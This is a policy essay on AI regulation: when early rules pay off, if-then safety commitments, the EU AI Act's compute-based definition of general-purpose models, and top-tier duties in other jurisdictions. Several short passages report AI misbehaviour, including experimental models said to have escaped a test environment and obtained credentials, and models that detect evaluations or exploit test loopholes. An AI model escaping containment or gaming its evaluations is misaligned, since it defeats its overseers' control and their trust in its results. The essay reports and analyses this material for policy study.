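In their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede more about the danger. In 2025 they wrote that automated searches for security flaws tend to favour defenders. By May 2026 they thought AI might change that, and that hospitals, schools and power grids were at real risk. They also accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. But they think restricting access to the best models gains a few months at most, because open-weight models catch up.

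A few months can be valuable if defenders use them, which is why Mythos Preview went first to companies that could fix their own software. The larger difficulty for resilience is political, because it needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the US government is bad at this. If resilience depends on governments becoming more competent, it may not be ready in time.

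### When is it cheaper to wait?

A simple example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a rule costs 2 units and would prevent a harm of 100 if a certain risk is real. A government can pass the rule now, or wait until the evidence shows whether the risk is real. If it waits and the risk is real, a share s of the harm falls before it passes the rule. Let p be the probability that the risk is real:

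cost of acting now = 2

expected cost of waiting = p × (100s + 2)

Acting now is cheaper if

p > 2 / (100s + 2)

If 20% of the harm occurs during the wait, the break-even probability is 2/22, or about 9%. If only 2% occurs, it is 2/4, or 50%. Two people who agree on how likely the risk is can disagree about whether to wait because one expects the harm to build up slowly and the other expects much of it to occur before the proof is in.

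The example assumes that the rule prevents all the harm still to come, that it costs the same now or later, that waiting settles the question for certain, and that an unneeded rule wastes the full 2 units. It also treats a small chance of a large loss as no worse than a certain, smaller loss with the same expected value.

If the risk is real, the government pays for the rule either way, so that cost cancels out. The break-even probability then depends on W, the amount an unneeded rule wastes, and L, the harm an early rule would prevent during the wait:

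break-even probability = W / (W + L)

This makes it easy to change the assumptions:

| Assumption | If 20% of the harm falls during the wait | If 2% falls during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 9% | 50% |
| The rule, early or late, prevents only half the harm | 17% | 67% |
| Lawmakers quickly repeal an unneeded rule, which wastes only 0.5 | 2% | 20% |
| An unneeded rule stays for years and wastes 10 | 33% | 83% |

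A bad early rule does the most damage if it also blocks a better one. Suppose the total harm would be 100 without a rule, and either rule would impose a burden of 2. The early rule would prevent half the harm and could not be replaced, while a later rule would prevent all the harm still to come. If the risk is real and 20% of the harm occurs during the wait, acting now leads to a loss of 52 (2 from the rule and 50 from the remaining harm), and waiting leads to a loss of 22 (20 from harm during the wait and 2 from the rule). If the risk isn't real, waiting leads to no loss, while acting now still leads to a loss of 2. Under these assumptions, waiting is better however likely the risk is.

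This is the entrenchment that Bengio and colleagues warn about, and Winter and Bullock make it central to their case. They observe that regulation is hard to reverse once a government has committed to it, so they would avoid strict rules for now. They would also spend heavily on preparing to regulate, by hiring experts, setting up secure testing and giving agencies flexible powers. This takes years, so a government that starts only once the danger is plain will be late. (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar complaint about political institutions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.)

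The example also supports the argument of Casper and colleagues. Waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something in the meantime. If it learned nothing, the choice would be between the rule and no rule, and the rule would be worth passing whenever p was above 2%. Suppose p is 10% and 20% of the harm would occur during an ordinary wait. Acting now would cost 2 units, and waiting would have an expected cost of 2.2. If a reporting duty revealed the danger sooner, so that only 2% of the harm occurred first, the expected cost of waiting would drop to 0.4. The duty would be worth having if it cost less than 1.6 units, the saving compared with acting now.

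Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations as a basis for policy, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate p and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The costs are uncertain too, and a restriction might even increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should choose a policy from the table alone. But a government that refuses to estimate p still has to choose, and the example at least shows what it needs to find out: how fast the harm would arrive, how well the rule would work and how easily lawmakers could change it.

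### Limits on development now

Some people want governments to limit AI development. In 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause on "giant AI experiments". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, says two events revived that debate in September 2026: experimental OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and gained access to credentials linked to the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Desai (2026), in *Four priorities for India's AI policy*, says proposals now include an international treaty to ban superintelligence, on the grounds that such systems might escape human control and adopt goals of their own. Desai wants India to help negotiate a global agreement on keeping AI under control.

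The case for limits is strongest if the harm would come all at once and could not be undone. In the example, the full harm of 100 would then occur before there was proof, so a rule that causes a loss of 2 would be worth passing if the probability of harm were above 2%. Halting development would cause a much larger loss because it would also delay the benefits. If that loss were 50, a halt would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 50%. People who favour a halt generally have a much larger harm in mind, such as human extinction. If the harm were 10,000, the same halt would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%.

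Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits could be just as large, because advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that research would continue in authoritarian states. The second point is serious, but it is a stronger objection to a halt in one country than to the treaty many advocates want.

Sinha thinks the whole debate rests on misleading metaphors. Sinha says fear of rogue machine minds takes over the discussion about once a year and misdirects both public concern and the law. Shinde (2026) reports in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* that the Indian government sees no reason to slow its own AI work and relies mainly on existing laws. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Shinde that frontier AI needs an independent regulator that can delay an unsafe release. Creating such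 a regulator would be a much smaller step than a ban.

AI companies have moved towards restraint too. In January 2026 Amodei was asking for transparency rules, safety research and controls on chip exports to China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By September he had published an essay, "We must pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI had told staff that he was willing to slow down. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* suggests that this was mostly for show, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that Anthropic has since said it is delaying its next model to make it safer. Delaying a model is a sacrifice, but a company can end a voluntary delay whenever a competitor gets ahead.

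### Who gains from early rules

Critics also fear that early rules will protect the largest companies. The simplest argument is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A cost of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 50% for one that earns $10 million. Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem by exempting small developers. Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdens that unfairly favour established companies.

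Narayanan and Kapoor's version is harder to answer with an exemption. They object to licences for powerful models and bans on open-weight ones, which they call nonproliferation. Such rules limit who may have the technology, so more products would depend on a few companies' models, and one flaw could expose them all. Fewer outside researchers would have the access to look for flaws. This is a strong argument against licensing but a weak one against reporting duties, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support.

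### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if a model shows a specified ability. For example, a company might promise to strengthen its security if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about whether or when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who think it never will should expect the promise to place little burden on them.

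In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks that set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bommasani and colleagues describe how such plans worked in practice. In February Anthropic reported a substantial chance that its next model would need stricter protections, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. To give itself time to prepare, Google had set that level below the point at which a model could cut the cost of a major attack about tenfold.

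The faster an ability improves, the lower the level at which the alarm has to go off. Suppose a test takes one month and the safeguard takes six months to build, so the company needs seven months' warning. If the ability doubles every seven months, the company can set the alarm at half the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 3.4-fold (2^(7/4)) in seven months, so the alarm has to go off at about 30% of the dangerous level. Real abilities don't grow this steadily, and forecasters have lately underestimated them, so a prudent company would set the alarm even lower.

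The commitment fails if the tests don't detect the ability in time. Models that can distinguish tests from real use make this more likely, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models also exploit loopholes in tests. Weak tests strengthen the case for acting early. In the break-even example, a good test keeps the share of harm that occurs during the wait to 2%. If the test instead misses the ability three times in ten, and 20% of the harm occurs before anyone notices in those cases, the average share rises to 7.4%. The probability above which acting now is the better choice then drops from 50% to 21%.

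It also matters what a company does when a test is inconclusive. If it acts only on proof of danger, every weakness in the test makes release more likely. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to add protections. Bengio noted in 2025 that some frameworks go further and require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Even that can come too late. The OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident were still experimental, so a commitment that covers such cases must also apply during training and testing. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, so a company can usually change its own threshold.

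### What would change people's minds

Winter and Bullock say what would end their waiting. If AI progress levelled off, most of their preparations would be unnecessary, and if transformative AI were close and serious dangers were appearing, strict rules might be needed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that a new technical breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. They do plan an early warning system to show when AI agents pass certain levels of ability, and they expect those levels to put their view under more strain. The other entries in the table follow from each side's argument:

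| Position | Evidence for stricter rules | Evidence for lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof of marginal risk | Trials or attacks in which AI clearly adds to the danger | Good trials of current models that find no added danger |
| Start with rules that produce evidence | Company records or incidents that reveal serious risks | Years of costly reports that reveal little |
| Build resilience | Attacks that succeed against well-funded defences | Defences that hold as models improve |
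| Prepare to regulate | Transformative AI close, with serious dangers appearing | A lasting halt in AI progress |
| Limit development now | Further escapes from the developers' control | Reliable control of the most capable models under hostile testing |

A single incident may not settle the disagreement. Someone who wants a halt can take the Hugging Face incident as proof that developers cannot contain their models, while someone who favours resilience can take it as a reason for online platforms to improve their security. Narayanan and Kapoor have joined people who expect superintelligence soon in several efforts to agree on indicators. Such an agreement is most useful if it is made before the next incident, when neither side knows which view that incident will favour.

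## How does EU law decide that a model is general-purpose?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Because these duties apply only if the model is general-purpose, companies need to know which models qualify. The EU did not give them a test they could apply until July 2025.

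### A late addition to the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, required only transparency for some others, and imposed no specific duties on the rest. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that a model with many possible uses has no obvious place in such a scheme.

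The Commission's draft did not include general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added them, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted its version in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament's version of June 2023 was the first to take full account of the new chatbots, and it defined foundation models and general-purpose AI systems separately. The subject became one of the most controversial in the final negotiations, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

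The final text dropped the term "foundation model". It defines a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) and a general-purpose AI system in Article 3(66), and regulates them separately. The special duties apply to providers of models, while most of the rest of the Act applies to systems and still depends on how those systems are used.

The international safety reports count a bot that only answers questions about parcels as general-purpose AI because it runs on a general-purpose model. But Gstrein and colleagues explain that under Article 3(66), the system itself must also be able to serve a variety of purposes. The parcel bot would probably fail that test, though its model would still be general-purpose.

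A system with many purposes can still fall under the rules for high-risk uses. In draft guidance published in May 2026, the Commission says it will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses (summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

### Early attempts at a definition

The Council's 2022 definition covered any AI system that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, translating or detecting patterns. Critics thought this was much too broad. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warned that it might even cover linear regression, a basic statistical method for fitting a straight line to data. They also cite a survey of EU start-ups in which 45% said their systems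 were general-purpose under the draft definition and another 13% were not sure.

Uuk and colleagues collected competing definitions of general-purpose AI and found that nearly all of them depended on how many different things a system can do. They then compared four ways to decide whether a system can do enough different things to qualify.

The simplest way to decide is to count tasks. One proposal would have called a system general-purpose if it could do at least ten tasks on an official EU list. But the count depends on how finely the list divides the work. O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists about 19,500 tasks, with recommending economic policies and advising on them as separate entries. It also lists about 300 broader activities. A system could easily do ten of the tasks on the long list but fewer than ten of the activities on the short one.

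Counting tasks also ignores how well a system does them. A basic autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but very badly. The second approach therefore measures performance on each task, which requires choosing benchmarks and a pass mark. The third looks at how easily a system learns new tasks from a few examples or none. Uuk and colleagues illustrate this with AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on the language model GPT-3, whose players found prompts that let them use GPT-3's other abilities.

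The fourth approach looks for emergent abilities, which appear as developers make a model larger. This addresses the worry about unplanned skills well, but it is hard to use as a legal test because people can't always identify such abilities in advance. Uuk and colleagues offered the four approaches as a starting point and did not choose between them. The final definition draws mainly on the first two, since it requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks competently.

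### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of AI model, but it does not define "AI model". Sun and colleagues criticise the practice of defining subtypes, such as the general-purpose model, without first clearly defining a model.

It then mentions models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". A self-supervised model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word, so people don't have to label the examples. Because the word "including" comes before this phrase, models trained in other ways can qualify too.

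The main requirement is "significant generality". The model must also be "capable" of competently doing "a wide range of distinct tasks". Because the final text uses the word "capable", a model can qualify even if its provider recommends it for only one job. The Council's draft relied instead on what the provider intended. The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, how different two tasks must be to count as distinct, or how well a model must perform to be competent.

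It makes no difference whether the provider places the model on the market as a download, through internet access or as a physical copy. It must also be possible to build the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", which is easy to satisfy. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, guide interpretation but are not binding. Recital 97 mostly repeats the main requirement. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. Under Recital 98, which contains the only number, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as general-purpose. The recital does not define how much data is a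 large amount.

### From 10²² to 10²³ FLOP

The Commission filled that gap with training compute, which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) proposed a first version of this test, which presumed that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training had taken more than 10²² FLOP. The Commission argued that nobody could write a complete list of the tasks that make a model general, and that benchmarks were still "too immature" to serve as reliable criteria. It also wanted a test that small companies could easily check.

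The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), came out on 18 July 2025. A model now normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or it can generate images or video from text.

The Commission raised the threshold tenfold because it chose different models as examples, not because it changed its view of how capable a model has to be. Both thresholds were meant to match the compute that developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters. Academic groups and non-profits had trained several of the draft's examples purely for research, using less than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover, and looked at widely used models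 instead.

The Commission singles out language because people use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because it thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but it counts those that work from text as general-purpose because they can produce almost any picture a user describes.

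A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails one can still qualify if it can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

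The threshold appears to have stayed the same since then. Mayer Brown still gave it as 10²³ in a July 2026 update. That update dates the guidelines to 2026, but the European Commission's publication page dates them to July 2025, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists no later version in its official guidance up to 20 July 2026.

### Working out the compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. For many language models there is also a shortcut. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens,

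training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with a billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10⁹ × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²² FLOP

That is just below the threshold. The same model would reach 10²³ FLOP with about 16.7 trillion tokens, whereas it would have reached the draft threshold with 1.7 trillion. Recital 98 left "large amount of data" undefined, and the Commission in effect raised that amount tenfold between the draft and the final threshold.

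The Commission lists eight unnamed models that it used to set the final threshold. Two of them show how compute and size can point in opposite directions:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²³ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²² | No |
| The Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| The Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |

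Model A has far more than the billion parameters in recital 98 but falls below the compute threshold, while Model C meets it with fewer than a billion. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10²² FLOP for a model that used 1.1 × 10²³.

Most well-known models are far above the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, so the developer of a large chatbot model can tell that it is general-purpose without calculating its training compute. According to The Stack, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be above it.

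### Chatbots, transcribers and chess players

The European Commission works through a series of imaginary models. Those in the table all have a training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| Model | Meets both conditions? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Very likely |
| Speech transcriber | Yes, because it generates text | No, if it can only transcribe |
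| Music generator that sings lyrics | Yes, because it generates speech | No, if it can only make music |
| Chess player | No | No, if it can only play games |
| Weather model | No | No, if it can only model weather |

The transcriber easily passes the numerical test, and the Commission excludes it only because transcribing speech is a narrow set of tasks. That is clearly right here, but the guidelines contain no method for deciding when a set of tasks stops being narrow, so classification can still depend on the vague wording of Article 3(63).

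Models trained only on code are harder to classify. The Commission's draft guidelines suggested that such a model might fall outside the category because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit that example and treat code as a kind of text. The change was sensible because programmers write software for banks, hospitals and power stations, so coding could count as one task or as thousands. Claude Mythos Preview has since shown how closely skill at programming is tied to skill at breaking into software.

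The guidelines are inconsistent in at least one place. They treat a model that only sharpens images as meeting the conditions because it generates images, but the test in the final version mentions only images made from text. The example is probably left over from the draft, which covered all image generators. The mistake doesn't change the outcome here, because the model is too narrow to qualify as general-purpose.

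### Models of proteins and genomes

The two conditions work less well for biology models. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, and Evo 2 works with genomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both as general-purpose AI because developers can adapt them to a variety of tasks. The reports have included such models since the 2024 interim report, and in 2025 Bengio named AlphaFold 3 and GPT-4o as examples of the most advanced general-purpose AI.

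Neither model would normally meet the EU's test, however much compute its developer used, because neither generates human language or images from text. The Commission's list of excluded models also includes one trained specifically to model "physical systems", a description that could fit a protein model fairly well.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine this gap using another family of protein models in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It can design new proteins, predict a protein's shape and suggest what the protein does. The Act leaves open whether generality within a single field is enough, so these could count as distinct tasks or as one task, protein design.

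Qureshi and colleagues worry that a model like ESM3 could help someone design a biological weapon. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They admit that this judgement is subjective and based on the model's documentation, and researchers disagree about how much biological tools add to the danger. But if the worry is justified, the Act's definition of general-purpose could exclude models that pose biological risks. The Act's extra safety duties cover those risks, but they apply only to the most capable general-purpose models.

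The language condition may not be the only obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues give the training compute of the smallest ESM3 model, which anyone can download, as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the threshold. But they also report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and learned from 771 billion tokens. By the Commission's formula, that comes to only

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's own service. If so, training the freely available model took about a fifteenth of the threshold compute, and that model would still not meet the normal test even if the Commission dropped the language condition.

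The Commission could still make an exception and classify ESM3 as general-purpose, which Qureshi and colleagues see as the quickest remedy. They would combine this with new guidelines that recognise generality within a field. They also consider amending the Act so that the Commission could impose the safety duties on a dangerous model without first classifying it as general-purpose. An amendment would take longer, but it fits the problem best, because the reason to regulate ESM3 is what it might help someone make, and that would be just as worrying if the model could do nothing else.

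### When a modified model has a new provider

The Commission generally considers a company that modifies another company's model to be a provider itself if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If a company retrains all the parameters of a language model, the formula turns this into a rule about data. The number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out:

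6 × P × (new tokens) > ⅓ × 6 × P × (original tokens)

new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

A company that adapts a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take on a model provider's duties only if it trained the model on more than 5 trillion new ones. The supplier of a hospital note-taker can therefore fine-tune a model on medical conversations without taking on these duties. Even a company that exceeds this threshold has to document only its own changes. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

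If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one in the most capable tier. The draft had applied fixed limits like these to all modifiers. The Commission switched to a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would have caught small changes to large models and missed big changes to small ones.

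The one-third rule is weak because very little training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Anthropic nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in one set of dilemmas with 3 million tokens of training, less than a millionth of the 5 trillion in the example above. The fine-tuning that made chatbots warmer but less accurate was also small. A company that made a model less safe with as little training would be far below the one-third threshold, so it would not become the provider of the model, though it might have duties as the provider of a finished product.

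The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after its main pre-training run, including updates after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must therefore keep the model's documentation up to date, but doesn't have to start the process again for each new version.

There may be no correct place to draw these lines. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner has replaced every part. The Act's test for high-risk systems depends partly on whether a change alters the intended purpose, but a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing what the original and modified models can do, or how they answer the same questions,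 but they do not propose a cut-off. Easier measures such as compute could replace these comparisons, but only after experiments had shown that they predict changes in behaviour.

### Can anyone measure generality?

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 15 outside experts to work on questions like these. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, one group (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure generality directly. They started with 14 mental abilities drawn from research on human intelligence and kept the four they thought most relevant: finding and attending to information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and forming concepts, and reasoning with logic and numbers.

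They tested models on more than 16,000 questions, after a language model had rated how much of each ability each question demands. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, the same idea as METR's time horizon. Averaging the scores gives a single number that a regulator could compare with a cut-off.

Burden and colleagues report these averages for 15 language models, none of them recent by now. The number that would count as general-purpose depends heavily on the cut-off:

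| Minimum average score | Models that qualify, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, a close relative of the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 2.30, so a cut-off of 3 would exclude the kind of model that had alarmed lawmakers in 2023. Burden and colleagues think a cut-off of 4 fits most people's intuitions, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model that it includes, but GPT-4o averages only 3.90 in their own table. They leave the choice of cut-off to the authorities.

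More fundamentally, this method measures how able a model is at least as much as how general it is. A model that is mediocre at everything scores low, although it may be as general as a better one. The Act requires competence, so some minimum score is reasonable, but a high cut-off would turn a test of generality into a test for advanced models. The method would probably not settle the biological cases either, because it first excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks.

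The scores do show a weakness in using size as a guide. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.13, while a Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 3.73. Developers can now build broad abilities into fairly small models, so a threshold based on parameters and data may increasingly miss models as capable as those above it.

Direct measurement also has practical difficulties. Burden and colleagues would like to tie the scale to human performance, so that only one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. Confirming directly that only one person in 100,000 could answer a question would mean testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest estimating the upper levels from easier questions. Developers might also train on the test questions, or deliberately make a model do badly to stay out of the category. The Commission has left open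 using benchmarks later. For now, training compute has the advantage that a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

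## Which general-purpose models carry extra safety duties?

Most companies whose models pass the EU's test for generality have duties such as documentation, but only those with models in a top tier must look for dangerous abilities and reduce the risk. California, New York and South Korea have similar tiers, so governments require companies to assess far fewer models than the international reports count as general-purpose. Most of these laws define the top tier by training compute, which is easy to measure but is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

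### The EU's top tier

The AI Act calls the models in its top tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model, and to have a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its potential harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

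The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risk" for the effects of widespread deployment. It would class a model that helps someone carry out a huge cyberattack as an example of malicious use, while in EU law this is close to a textbook systemic risk. Job losses from thousands of mediocre chatbots would be a systemic risk in the report's sense, but would not be a reason to put any of those chatbots in the EU's top tier.

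The Act allows the Commission to choose benchmarks for measuring high-impact capabilities. Until it does, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model with 100 billion parameters exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Because providers reserve their chips well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. They may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists. The notice must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and explain the method. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep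 counting, because further training at any point in the model's life adds to the total.

In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must provide evidence, such as actual or predicted benchmark scores showing that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing systemic risk, and a model that needs them still poses that risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties stop, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

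The Commission decides whether a model is among the "most advanced" by comparing it with other models at the time of the notice, not with a fixed level of ability. A model trained today with just over 10²⁵ FLOP is far behind the leading models, so its developer should have a good argument for leaving the tier. Leaving the tier, which lawmakers wrote as an exception, could become the usual outcome for models of that size.

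### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also put a general-purpose model in the top tier even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use the model. The benchmark results can cover how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

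This makes designation much better than the threshold for catching a small but able model. But designation depends on someone noticing the model, testing it and building a case, whereas a provider whose model meets the threshold has to come forward itself. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

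Designation would not close the gap for biology models such as ESM3 unless the Commission first classified them as general-purpose.

### How other governments draw the line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the pattern for American law. It covered "dual-use foundation models" and required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature has amended its RAISE Act to follow California closely, and the Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam, in *United States*.

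*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress, none of which is law. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July, has detailed definitions. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it, but had not released the full new text by 29 November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (press release, Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and its announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier models" without giving a threshold.

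| Law or proposal | Models that carry the extra duties | How it draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | "General-purpose AI models with systemic risk"; presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Breadth, ability and compute; designation can also consider reach |
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | "Dual-use foundation model": "trained on broad data", with "at least tens of billions of parameters" and high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk; reports due above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Breadth, size, ability and compute |
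| California, SB 53 (2025) | "Frontier model": a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations"; heavier duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Breadth, compute and developer's size |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | "Frontier model", above 10²⁶ operations; developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Breadth, compute and developer's size |
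| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by decree, 10²⁶ FLOP, and that meet further criteria on risk | Compute and risk |
| China, interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Public services using models that generate text, images, audio or video, if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities"; no compute figure | Kind of output and public influence |
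| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | "Frontier model": a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations"; heavier duties for developers with large revenue and AI spending | Breadth, compute and developer's size |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | "The most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", in the sponsor's description | Ability, as described |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, late 2026) | "Frontier models", in the sponsors' description | Ability, as described |

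(The July text of the FRONTIER Act prints its threshold as "10✖26", which a literal reader would take to mean 260 operations. A pocket calculator would qualify within minutes. Nobody seems to doubt what the sponsors meant.)

Most of these definitions include breadth, but only to establish which models could have extra duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a foundation model is one that learned from broad data, that its developer "designed for generality of output", and that people can adapt to many different tasks. California's definition is the same. Thousands of models meet that description, and the laws then use compute to select the few that have extra duties. The word "designed" also makes the definition depend partly on the maker's intentions, which the EU dropped from its final definition.

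A cluster of chips that needs 116 days to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 12. A model trained on that cluster for two months would carry extra duties in the EU but not in California.

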